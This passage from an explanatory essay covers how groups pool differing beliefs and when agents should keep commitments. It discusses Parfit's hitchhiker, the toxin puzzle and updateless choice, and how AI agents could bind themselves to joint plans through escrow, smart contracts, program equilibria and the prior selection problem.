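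Dietrich proves that only one family of methods avoids this in general. The group must take a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. To compute that average, the group raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products across states so that they add up to 1. In the duel, this gives the first gentleman an 80% probability of winning, whether the group averages before or after the news. The proof assumes that small changes in the members' preferences have only small effects on the group's, and it covers cases with at least three possible states.

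Dietrich also requires the group to respect unanimity only when the members hold the same beliefs about everything. He chose this weak condition because people can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. Some may think Brexit is harmful because they believe that government advisers said so and are reliable. Others may think so because they believe that the advisers denied it and are always wrong. The 2004 condition would count their agreement as sound because they all conclude that Brexit is harmful.

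| How to judge the plan | Cake bet against an even split | Project with A's promise against safe jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own beliefs | Both prefer it | Both prefer it |
| Restricted condition alone | No verdict | No verdict |
| No-betting test | Fails | Passes |
| Equal weights, arithmetic average | Worse, 15 to 20 | Tie, 3 to 3 |
| Equal weights, geometric average | Worse, 15 to 20 | Better, 3.14 to 3 |

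The average payoffs in the last two rows show that whether the project is better than the safe jobs can depend on the method of pooling. The arithmetic average of 90% and 60% is 75%, which makes the two options equally good. The geometric average is 78.6%, which makes the project better.

A geometric average can also change when someone describes the possibilities in more detail. Suppose low demand could come from a recession or from a new competitor. A thinks a recession is nine times as likely as a competitor to be the cause, and B thinks the reverse. Listing the two causes separately raises the group's probability of high demand to 86%, although neither agent has changed its mind about demand. An arithmetic average would stay at 75%. Dietrich replies that thinking of new possibilities usually changes people's own probabilities, so in practice the arithmetic average is not stable either.

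In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2022) object to using one theorem to settle both how likely high demand is and how much each firm's payoff should count. They argue that the first is a question about evidence and the second is an ethical one, and that the best way to answer either may vary with the context. That seems a sound objection to fixed formulas. If A has a long record of accurate forecasts, the group should lean towards A's probabilities, but that record is no reason to care more about A's profits.

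### The case for letting agents act on their own beliefs

Every remedy so far rules out some plans that all the agents involved want. Defenders of the ordinary standard object that an agent is entitled to act on its own beliefs, just as it is on its own tastes. Nobody deceived Bob about the cake. He knows what Alice thinks and what he could lose, and he would rather bet than share.

Another objection is that outsiders cannot tell which agreements are spurious. If A pays 0.85 for a ticket on high demand, it may think high demand likely, or money may be worth more to its firm when demand is high. Outsiders cannot tell which from A's choices alone. Pivato and Tchouante report that the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont rejected aggregating beliefs and utilities separately, partly for such reasons. Sprumont keeps the rule that a group must follow every unanimous preference, but the group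 then no longer behaves like a single agent maximising expected utility.

Critch and Russell's machine accepts that drawback without ever adopting one view of the world as its owners' shared view, and it shifts weight towards whichever owners predict well. Betting can be useful for the same reason. In *The Bayesian Tyrant*, a king relies on a betting market for advice, then ruins it by requiring every trader to register a prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Most of the traders leave. The king's cousin explains that he should have trusted the market to move money towards those who predict well, whatever method they use. A ban on bets between people who disagree would also remove this incentive to predict well.

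These arguments are good for agents that risk only their own resources, but much weaker for agents that act for others. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending a private person's right to bet on an unusual belief, but not a pension fund's right to do so with its members' savings. A and B are in the fund's position because they negotiate for firms whose owners may not share their forecasts. An owner could reasonably ask for an explanation of the deal that does not require the other side to be mistaken.

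The no-betting test has the practical advantage that a regulator could apply it without finding out what anyone really believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking the parties to a large financial deal to produce a single set of probabilities under which all of them gain. The regulator would need to know the payoffs and how much risk each party can bear.

### Agents that reserve judgment

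In the examples so far, every agent has exact probabilities. A more cautious agent might consider a range of probabilities plausible, prefer one plan to another only if the first does at least as well across the whole range, and otherwise reserve judgment. Such agents make fewer bets. If Alice and Bob's ranges for a red cake have any probability in common, a pure bet cannot give both of them an expected gain across their whole ranges, because at that probability at least one of them has no expected gain.

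Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, ask whether a group should also respect its members' doubts. A natural rule is that if no member considers X at least as good as Y, the group should not either. They show that this rule, too, can rest on spurious unanimity. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think an event could plausibly have any probability from 20% to 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and would give Bob −70 if it happens and 30 if it doesn't. The status quo gives each of them 0.

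Ann will not judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, because she would expect 10 from the reform if the event had an 80% probability. Bob will not either, because he would expect 10 if the probability were 20%. Under the rule, the group must not make that judgement either, even though the reform gives the two of them an average of −20 whether or not the event happens. Ann and Bob have identical beliefs, but they reach the same verdict for opposite reasons, because each has picked a different probability from the range.

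Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always follows this rule can give weight to several members' tastes only if those members all have exactly the same prior. Otherwise it must adopt a single member's tastes. The proof assumes that, for each member, there are two outcomes between which only that member has a preference.

They get a better result by applying the rule only where members want the same outcomes. The group may then keep a range of probabilities, but for every way of picking one plausible probability from each member, that range must include some weighted average of the picks. Suppose the reform would now give both politicians 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, so that it is worth backing only if the event is at least 70% likely. Ann thinks the event is 60% to 80% likely and Bob thinks it is 20% to 30% likely, so neither is ready to back the reform. A group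 that kept only Ann's highest figure, 80%, would approve it anyway. Under the new rule, the group must keep some probability between Bob's 30% and Ann's 60%, so it can't approve the reform either.

### Locking in a deal early

All these worries grow when a deal is large and hard to undo. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers binding agreements about the world after artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Forethought argues that some gains exist only while the outcome is uncertain, just as a homeowner can insure against a lightning strike only before it happens. This is its reply to the many people who think such agreements should wait until everyone knows more.

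In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, and the loser will have 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. If they wait until one of them has a 99% chance of winning, the surplus left after giving each side the least it would accept falls from 9,800 units to 879.

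Forethought states that none of its deals depends on disagreement over the odds. The agreement to share resources would easily pass the no-betting test, because both sides gain from it at the probability they already share. Disagreement can prevent such a deal. If each power were 95% sure that it would win, each would demand at least 6,310 units, but there are only 10,000 to divide. Different beliefs encourage bets, but when all sides are optimistic about their own chances, that optimism discourages insurance, much as it keeps litigants from settling.

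Forethought's main worry is that people will commit themselves before they are wise enough. It distinguishes regret at losing a fair bet, which is no objection to the bet, from the more serious regret of realising that one's reasoning was poor even given what one knew. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave all its citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Many had no experience of share markets and were struggling with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

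Forethought suggests several safeguards. One is to let the parties renegotiate in stages, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed with a review after 30 years. But whoever is ahead at the review will demand better terms, and the parties wanted the deal partly to insure against uncertainty about who that would be. Another safeguard is a clause that voids the deal if a trusted AI system later finds that one party badly misjudged it.

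A clause that voids a deal if a party misjudged it suits insurance better than bets. Two parties to an insurance contract can share a 50% estimate of the risk, and both may have reasoned well whether or not the loss occurs. In a pure bet between agents who have pooled their evidence, at least one must have started with the wrong probability. The loser can therefore always claim to have misjudged the deal, and the winner will rarely collect if the clause is easy to invoke.

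A limit on stakes avoids that argument because nobody has to decide whose reasoning was at fault. Forethought mentions a cap of 10% on the share of their future resources that people may commit. A and B's project could go ahead under quite a tight limit. B will join for any promised payment above 1.5, so a maximum of 1.6 would allow the project while stopping the firms from raising the stakes of a side bet until one of them could not pay.

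## Whether an agent should keep a commitment it would now rather break

Suppose A and B have run their project, demand is low, and A owes B the promised 2. Nobody can make A pay, the firms will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will find out. A finishes at −2 if it pays and at 0 if it keeps the money. Decision theorists disagree about what a rational agent would do, and B's willingness to join the project depends on the answer.

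Two well-known puzzles resemble A's problem. In one, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a stranger finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a ride to town in return for payment on arrival. The stranger can tell whether the traveller means to pay. Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller and the fare is 100. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying, but the stranger would not take a traveller who would refuse to pay.

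In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money reaches your account in the morning, hours before you would have to drink. You are free to change your mind after you are paid, but if you already plan to do that at midnight, you don't intend to drink the toxin.

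The traveller who pays is still 900 better off than with no deal, and most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But if A pays, it ends up with −2, whereas its safe job would have given it 3. Some theories on which the traveller should pay therefore imply that A may keep its money.

### The orthodox answer

On the orthodox view, an act is rational if it has the best expected consequences from that moment on, so the traveller should keep the fare, you should leave the toxin alone, and A should keep its 2. Only a penalty or some later benefit, such as repeat business, could give A a reason to pay. In *Initiating Coordination*, Weirich (2007) accepts that a plan can be rational to adopt but irrational to carry out. Someone may sensibly plan to retaliate if attacked, because the plan deters attackers, yet have no good reason to retaliate after an attack.

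An orthodox agent that understands this cannot simply decide to be reliable. Kavka argues that reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. The billionaire's contract rules out hypnosis and side bets that would punish you for not drinking. A wise orthodox agent therefore makes only promises it will want to keep, or pays for a device that will make it want to keep them.

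The main objection is that such agents do badly by their own standards. The traveller stays in the desert, and A gets 3 instead of an expected 3.4. One could reply that rational agents have fewer options, as people with weak arms do. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, rejects the comparison, arguing that the traveller is able to hand over the money and would refuse only because of a theory about reasons.

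Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends the orthodox view by judging an act separately from the disposition that produces it. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and immune to threats. Taking the drug is rational, but if he then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, that act does not become rational just because his madness is useful. Likewise, the traveller may have good reason to become someone who pays, even though paying is a mistake.

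### Resolute choice

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, denies that paying is a mistake. The orthodox view assumes what he calls separability, that an agent partway through a plan should choose as it would if it faced the remaining options afresh. A resolute agent instead picks the best plan and carries it out.

Orthodox theorists say that an agent should foresee its own later choices because agents who do so fare better than agents who don't. He argues that, by the same standard, an agent should be resolute, because resolute agents fare better still. In his example, two players get 4 each if they cooperate, but the last to move could take 5 and leave the other 1. Orthodox players foresee this and either settle for 3 each or pay a third party to guarantee the last step. Resolute players cooperate and get 4 each without paying anyone.

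Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* presents the philosopher David Velleman's objection to choosing a theory of rational choice by how well its followers do. That choice must itself be rational by some theory. Orthodox and resolute theorists would judge it by different theories, so arguing for a theory this way assumes what it sets out to prove.

McClennen defends resoluteness as cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves, from which both gain. The traveller's later self does gain, since even in town the traveller would rather get the ride and pay the fare than be left in the desert. But once demand turns out to be low, A would rather have taken the safe job. Its later self has gained nothing from the cooperation, so this defence does not cover A's debt.

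McClennen also says that a resolute agent need not stick to a plan when it acquires new information about outcomes. If low demand counts as new information, a resolute agent never has to settle a lost bet. Verbeek suggests a narrower exception, for changes in information that the agent did not foresee. A foresaw low demand, because it gave low demand a 10% chance and agreed what to do about it, so under this exception A should pay. The narrower exception seems better for joint plans, but it favours dogmatic agents, since one that had thought low demand impossible could claim that the news was unforeseen even though its contract covered the case.

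### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended a similar position by comparing dispositions instead of plans. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), Gauthier concludes that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with those it expects to keep theirs, and otherwise maximises its own utility.

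Whether this disposition pays depends on how well others can recognise it. Suppose a partner trusts an agent that would keep its word with probability *p*, and one that would not with probability *q*. If a kept deal is worth *K* more to the agent than no deal, and a broken one is worth *D* more, it does better as a keeper when

p · K > q · D.

For the traveller, *K* is 900 and *D* is 1,000. If drivers trust 90% of honest travellers, honesty is the better disposition unless they also trust at least 81% of cheats. For A, *K* is 0.4 and *D* is 0.6, so keeping commitments is the better disposition only if B is more than 1.5 times as likely to trust a keeper as a cheat. Gauthier's calculation also allows for keepers who mistake a cheat for another keeper and get exploited, which makes the condition stricter.

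Parfit objects that Gauthier's argument shows at most that trustworthiness helps while agents are negotiating. An agent that could lose the disposition just before it had to keep its side of the agreement would do better still. He also reports a logical objection from Shelly Kagan. If the orthodox theory is true, Gauthier's rival theory is false, and if the orthodox theory is false, it does not matter that we should believe the rival by the orthodox theory's standards.

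In a later paper, Gauthier drops the idea that a rational commitment always stays rational. On the revised view, an agent should honour an assurance only if it expects to do better by honouring it than if it had never given one. The traveller still pays and you still drink the toxin. Gauthier points out that people who find drinking it mad would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into their mouths, if that would win them the million. Deciding to drink it would save them the uncomfortable night. *On the Rationalist* replies that the intention may be rational and the drinking irrational, since an intention is not a promise to yourself that you are obliged to keep.

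A's debt fails the new test, because paying leaves A with 5 less than its safe job would have. In a similar example from Gauthier, a farmer gets 5 by working alone. Exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, an average of 6.4. But under the test, an unlucky farmer should not return the help. The neighbour foresees this and declines, expecting 8 from the exchange but 9 from working alone. A is in a worse position than the farmer, because its payment falls due only when it has lost, so under the test it would never pay.

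Gauthier earlier held that an agent should look back at its original reasoning and act as it decided if that reasoning still seems sound given what it knew then. He gave up this view because an agent whose gamble has failed knows that its course of action has not served its aim. The worst case is a threat that would ruin the agent if it carried it out. Issuing such a threat might be rational if it will almost certainly work, but he could not accept that it would be rational to carry it out after it had failed.

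The new test seems too strict for ordinary bets. Verbeek notes that it is a fallacy to call a decision bad just because it turned out badly, and under the new test nobody could sincerely sell a single insurance policy. Gauthier's remedy is to judge a promise as part of a wider policy, though this does not help an agent with only one project. Each successful project leaves A 1 above its safe job, and each failure leaves it 5 below. A should therefore pay if it has already had five successes under a policy of making such promises, or if it expects to run at least 13 more projects worth an extra 0.4 each.

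### Team reasoning

Another approach has agents ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Weirich describes how the economist Michael Bacharach applied it to a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose High or Low without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. High seems obvious, but a player who only maximises expected utility should choose it only if the other player is likely enough to choose it too, and the other player faces the same problem. Players who think as a team pick the best combination, High and High, and each does their part.

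In *Planning in the We-mode*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2017) observe that team reasoning and planning both select an act by evaluating something larger than the act itself. Weirich objects that a team reasoner may knowingly act against its own considered preferences, which is hard to defend as rational. He would rather say that people who care about their team have different preferences to begin with.

Hi-Lo does not raise that problem, because nobody has to make a sacrifice. The hitchhiker case does, and the team's advice there depends on what the team values. Once the traveller is in town, the fare only moves money from one member of the team to the other, so a team that cares only about its total is indifferent to it. The team recommends paying only if it also cares about dividing the gains as agreed. The same is true of A's 2. A and B also have to settle whether the project was the best plan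 for "us", and they disagree about its odds. In the toxin puzzle, the only possible team is you tonight and you tomorrow, so the argument returns to resolute choice.

### Updateless choice

Updateless decision theories, which several AI researchers favour, give the firmest answer. An updateless agent considers whole policies, meaning rules that say what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy π that maximises

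Σₛ P₀(s) · U(π, s),

where P₀ is its prior, and then does what π says whatever it has observed. Observations still affect what it does, because the policy can assign different actions to them, but they never change the standard by which it judges the policy.

Under A's prior, a policy of promising and paying is worth 3.4, while promising and not paying is worth 3 if B can see through it, so A pays. By the same reasoning, the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker problem pays the driver, and the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle drinks the toxin if the scanner detects what their policy would have them do.

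| View | Hitchhiker | Toxin | A's debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox | Keeps the fare | Does not drink | Keeps the money |
| Resolute choice | Pays | Drinks | Pays, if low demand counts as foreseen |
| Constrained maximisation | Pays, if drivers can spot cheats | Drinks, if the scanner works | Pays, if B can spot cheats |
| Gauthier's later test | Pays | Drinks | Keeps the money, unless a wider policy covers the loss |
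| Team reasoning | Pays, if the agreed division matters | Drinks, if two selves can be a team | Unclear without shared odds |
| Updateless choice | Pays | Drinks | Pays |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people consider it a flaw in a theory if it recommends drinking the toxin. A more general objection is that an updateless agent relies entirely on its prior. If it adopts a policy of carrying out a ruinous threat, it will do so even after the threat has failed. Defenders reply that a good prior would favour policies that respond to evidence in nearly all cases. But every prior leaves things out, especially about how other agents think, and an agent that commits early knows less than it would later.

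### A debtor that has changed its mind

That objection is especially serious when beliefs differ. Suppose A got its 90% by combining two models of the market. It had 90% confidence in an optimistic model, under which the chance of high demand was 95%, and 10% in a pessimistic one, under which it was 45%. Low demand was 11 times as likely under the pessimistic model, so after seeing it, A's confidence in the optimistic model falls to 45%. A would now give another project of the same kind a 67.5% chance of success. At those odds, the project with the promise is worth only 2.05, so A would not agree to it again.

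The traveller does not have this problem, because reaching town is not evidence that the deal was a mistake. A would not have it either if it had bet on a coin that everyone knew to be fair, because one toss would not change its view of the coin. But when agents bet because they disagree, the event that leaves one of them in debt is usually also evidence against the belief that made the bet attractive to it. The loss also undermines Gauthier's appeal to a wider policy, because A now expects each further project to leave it worse off than its safe job.

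If A judges its promise by its revised odds, it will want to cancel whenever it has to pay, and B, expecting this, will not join. If A were instead completely certain of a 90% model, it would learn nothing from one failure and would still endorse the deal. B would therefore have reason to prefer a dogmatic partner to one that learns, which is a strange result for a theory of rationality.

Judging by the old prior avoids this, and A can do so without believing that the chance of high demand is still 90%. When A made the promise, it already gave the gloomy model a 10% chance of being right, so it had allowed for the possibility that it would later change its mind. B joined because it thought A was overconfident, and if A could withdraw on discovering that B was right, B would have gained nothing by being right.

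The case for paying is weaker if A finds a fault in the prior itself, such as a programming error that turned a 60% forecast into 90%. A then has no reason to think the 90% figure was ever a sensible guide. B's reliance on the promise may still give A a moral reason to pay, but neither resolute choice nor updateless choice was meant to rest on moral reasons. An agent could exclude such errors from its promises, but every debtor would then have a motive to look for one.

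### A prior from behind a veil of ignorance

A third possibility is to judge the plan from behind a veil of ignorance, as an agent that does not know whether it is A or B. The promised payment then cancels out, because the agent is as likely to receive it as to make it. The project alone is better than the safe job only if the probability of high demand is above 75%. But A puts that probability at 90% and B at 60%, so the agent behind the veil cannot tell which estimate to use.

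Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, reaches the same difficulty through a series of proposals for merging ideal agents into one. In the simplest, the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with weights set by bargaining. As the bet on the cake showed, this is not Pareto-optimal when beliefs differ. Ngo's next proposal therefore shifts weight towards the agents that predict well, as Critch and Russell's rule does.

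That still loses some gains from acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate help each other because each predicts what the other would do in return. Ngo imagines an agent that wants only paperclips but is in a universe where staples are much easier to make. It would like to help agents that want staples, in return for paperclips in universes where those are easier to make. But by the time it knows which universe it is in, it has nothing to gain from helping. Ngo therefore also requires each agent to keep the commitments it would have made earlier, when it had done less reasoning. This leads to commitment races, in which each agent tries to be the first to commit to accepting only deals that favour it.

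To stop the races, Ngo has the agents also keep any commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew who they were or what they valued. Agents in that position would not have wanted to race. But if the veil hides everything about an agent, it hides the agent's beliefs too. The commitments they would have made then depend on the prior used behind the veil, and the agents have no obvious way to know what that prior is.

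Ngo finally proposes that the agents choose a focal prior, one that nobody could have picked to suit themselves and that many kinds of agent would find easy to reason about. Ngo accepts that nobody could compute what the resulting agent should do. One critic doubts that commitment races would stop even behind the veil of ignorance. If a few powerful agents stood to gain enormously from aggression, an agent that might turn out to be one of them could favour aggression. Ngo replies that aggression would then be the best outcome. That follows only if one is willing to add up utilities across agents, however extreme some of them are.

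The same critic points out that several priors might seem equally natural and that each would favour different agents, so the race would start again over which prior to use. A and B could easily face this problem if they agree to bet on demand at odds that are fair by a neutral prior. Suppose B pays A 1 if demand is high. An arithmetic average of their beliefs gives high demand a probability of 75%, so A should pay B 3 if demand is low. A geometric average gives 78.6%, so A should pay about 3.67. Both agents expect to gain from either bet, but A expects 0.60 under the arithmetic average and 0.53 under the geometric, while B expects 0.60 and 0.87. A therefore has a reason to announce early that it will accept only the arithmetic average, and B has a reason to insist on the geometric average first.

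## How AI agents could bind themselves to a joint plan

A may follow a theory of rationality under which it would pay its debt, but this helps B only if B can tell that A follows it. With a commitment device, B does not need to know how A reasons, because the device either makes the payment automatic or penalises A for not paying. But the agents then have to trust the device.

### Deposits, penalties and mediators

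With escrow, A hands 2 to a third party before the project starts. The third party returns the money to A if demand is high and gives it to B if demand is low. A has no decision left to make once demand turns out to be low, so B can count on the payment and joins. Escrow is worthwhile if it costs A less than 0.4 and B less than 0.2, the amounts they expect to gain from the deal. A's cost includes whatever it could have earned with the money while it was in escrow.

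With a penalty, A keeps the money but owes a fine if it fails to pay B. If a breach leads to a fine with probability *q*, A will pay B if the fine is above 2/*q*. An enforcer that catches half of all breaches must therefore charge more than 4, which deters A only if A, or the firm behind it, has that much to lose. Courts can act as the enforcer, but Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that legal contracts leave gaps and are costly to enforce.

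An enforcer can punish only what it can observe. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose breach can be seen from how the game is played. A's promise to pay 2 is one of these, but a promise to work hard on the project might not be. In another paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a leader who commits both to an action and to payments that depend on the outcome, much as A does. They give a fast method of finding the leader's best commitment in some kinds of game and prove that the problem is NP-hard in others, which means that no known method for those games stays fast as they grow.

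A smart contract replaces the escrow agent with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A sends its deposit to the program, which releases the deposit to A or B depending on the demand figure it receives. No escrow agent can then steal the deposit, but someone still has to supply the figure.

A mediator takes over the agents' decisions as well as their money. Each agent may delegate to the mediator or act for itself. If both delegate, the mediator runs the project and pays B when demand is low. If only one does, the mediator takes the safe job on that agent's behalf. Delegating is then risk-free, since an agent whose partner stays out still gets the 3 it would have got anyway. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) traces such arrangements to work by Moulin and Vial in 1978 and by Kalai in 1981. But a mediator may have interests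 of its own. Schlegel and Sun cite a result by Akbarpour and Li that many standard auction rules become unworkable if the auctioneer can exploit what bidders reveal. A mediator may therefore need a commitment device too.

### Programs that read one another's code

Software agents could also bind themselves without a third party by writing their promises in code that their partners can read. The obvious promise, "I will if you will", is not precise enough. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. If each will go if and only if the other goes, two outcomes satisfy their promises: both go, or both stay at home. If one of them will instead go if and only if the other stays at home, no outcome satisfies both promises.

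Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoids this circularity by having programs compare their texts instead of predicting each other's behaviour. For the joint project, A and B could both submit this program:

```
IF my partner's program = this program THEN
    join the project
    IF demand is low AND my role is A THEN pay 2 to B
ELSE
    take the safe job
```

If both agents submit the program, the project goes ahead, and A expects 3.4 and B 3.2. If A deletes the line about paying, the texts no longer match, so B's program takes the safe job and A gets 3. B cannot gain by changing its copy either. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which agents choose programs. The program must also control A's money until demand is known, or A could submit it and later block the transfer.

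Tennenholtz proves that programs like this can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. With many players, each program compares its text with all the others, and if one player's text differs, the rest switch to whatever strategy most limits that player's payoff. A and B each have a threat point of 3, because either can always take the safe job. So for each payment from 1.5 to 6, there is a program that sustains it. The proof assumes that the players share a programming language and that every program finishes running.

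Failure remains an equilibrium as well. If B's program takes the safe job whatever it reads, A gains nothing by submitting the matching program.

The main weakness of this approach is that it requires identical text. An extra space in B's copy would stop the project from going ahead. Engineers working separately at two firms would almost never produce the same file, even if their programs behaved identically.

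Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the comparison with a search for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem bound to wait for each other for ever, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents this. If □P means that P is provable, the theorem is

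□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement P would be true if it were provable, then one can prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. A proof of P would show each FairBot that its partner cooperates, and each would then cooperate, so anyone who reads their code can prove that P is true if it is provable. P is therefore provable, and both programs find a proof and cooperate, even if their code differs. FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects, provided its proof system proves only true statements. But it may defect against a partner that would have cooperated, because no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*).

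Instead of checking whether its partner's text matches its own, a program can also simulate its partner. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner's program playing against it and copies the partner's action. Without the outright cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other endlessly. With ε at 1%, a chain of simulations lasts about 100 steps on average before one program cooperates outright, and the programs at every earlier step then cooperate too.

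This approach still cooperates one time in 100 with a partner that always defects. If B used it with an A that never paid, B would lose 0.6 each time it joined, or 0.006 on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs of this kind need shared randomness to sustain everything that Tennenholtz's programs can. The players with near-tied options also needed shared randomness.

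### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) considers any commitment devices, not just programs, that can respond to one another without circularity. It proves that, for any two-player game, a single "universal" commitment game has equilibria that attain every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs. A pair is feasible if some combination of choices, or a lottery over combinations, produces it. It is individually rational if neither player gets less than it could secure against a hostile opponent. Commitment is voluntary, because each player may still play the original game without a device. The name comes from the folk theorems for repeated games, in which the threat of future punishment sustains a similar range of payoffs.

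The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players with private information, but adds a condition called incentive compatibility, which means that no player can gain by acting as if its private information were different. In some bargaining problems, no efficient plan meets this condition.

DiGiovanni and Clifton remove the condition by letting the devices also control what each player reveals. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory. Country 1 offers a split but does not know how strong country 2's army is. If country 2 is strong, it may reject the offer and fight. It could avoid war by admitting inspectors, but they would discover its weak point, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2's device therefore reveals everything if country 1's device is bound to the agreed split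 and to leaving the weak point alone, and reveals nothing otherwise.

In the general version, too, devices share their information and carry out the plan if they match the agreed ones. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information with each other and punish that player without telling it anything. Every efficient plan can then be an equilibrium, as long as each player expects to do at least as well under the plan as under punishment. The theorem also requires that nobody can disclose false information, that the players can observe a trustworthy random signal, and that they have a common prior over one another's private information.

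DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version that uses simulation and does not require identical code. Its players can gain a little by deviating, but no more than

u × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1],

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 1%, that is about 2% of *u*.

### What changes without a common prior

The matching program for the joint project works without a common prior. A evaluates it using its own probability of 90%, and B using its own of 60%. If the programs do not match, the result is the safe job, whose value both agents agree on.

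Private information makes different priors a bigger obstacle. Each player in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem compares the plan with the punishment. Each could use its own probabilities to do this, but the others would then have to know them to choose a punishment that deters it. For example, a threat that a country's rivals consider serious will not keep it to the plan if it thinks they are too weak to hurt it.

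An equilibrium will usually still exist. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2026) proves this for a broad class of games, under a condition that holds whenever each player has a finite number of possible types, meaning possible sets of private information. The condition can fail when two players observe the same signal from a continuous range. But the existence of an equilibrium is not much help to agents who do not know each other's priors and so cannot work out what it is.

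In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton gives an example of the damage this can do. An agent demands resources from a target and threatens to do something terrible if the target refuses. The target does not know whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat. The target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, so it should give in if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 20%. A threatener that can bind itself will do so if it expects the target to give in.

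Now suppose the target puts the chance at 10%, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 30%. The threatener binds itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both. This could not have happened if they had used a common figure and both known it, because the target would have given in if the figure were above 20%, and the threatener would not have bound itself if it were below 20%.

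Clifton calls the need to settle on such a figure the prior selection problem, and suggests that AI developers agree in advance on how their agents will set the figure in high-stakes encounters. If the agents averaged their reported probabilities, the target would gain by reporting a lower probability than it believed. The developers could instead agree on a formula that scores how well each candidate probability fits data that both sides can see, and use the best-scoring one. One commenter replied that developers able to coordinate this closely could build one agent instead, and that threats would not go wrong if even one side knew exactly whom it was facing. But developers with different goals may be willing to agree on a formula and on nothing else. They might still argue about which formula to use, as A and B would over arithmetic and geometric averages.

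### Agents that can commit still have to choose a plan

Clifton also describes an equilibrium selection problem, which arises even when the agents have no private information. A and B both gain from any payment between 1.5 and 6. The Nash bargaining solution picks 3.75, but they don't have to use it. Suppose each must choose between a firm and a flexible commitment without seeing the other's choice, and that if their commitments allow a range of payments, they settle on the midpoint. The table gives A's expected payoff and then B's.

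| | B accepts 2 or more | B accepts no less than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A pays at most 2 | Payment of 2: 3.4 and 3.2 | No deal: 3 and 3 |
| A pays up to 5 | Payment of 3.5: 3.25 and 3.8 | Payment of 5: 3.1 and 4.4 |

A should be firm if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to be flexible, and B should be firm if it thinks A is more than 25% likely to be flexible. If both estimates are above these thresholds, both agents commit firmly and end up doing their safe jobs.

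Reading code does not prevent this if the agents write their programs before they see each other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. The first assistant thinks the second's program probably demands slot 2 but yields to any program that always insists on slot 1, so its best reply is to always insist on slot 1. The second assistant believes the reverse and always insists on slot 2, so the meeting does not take place.

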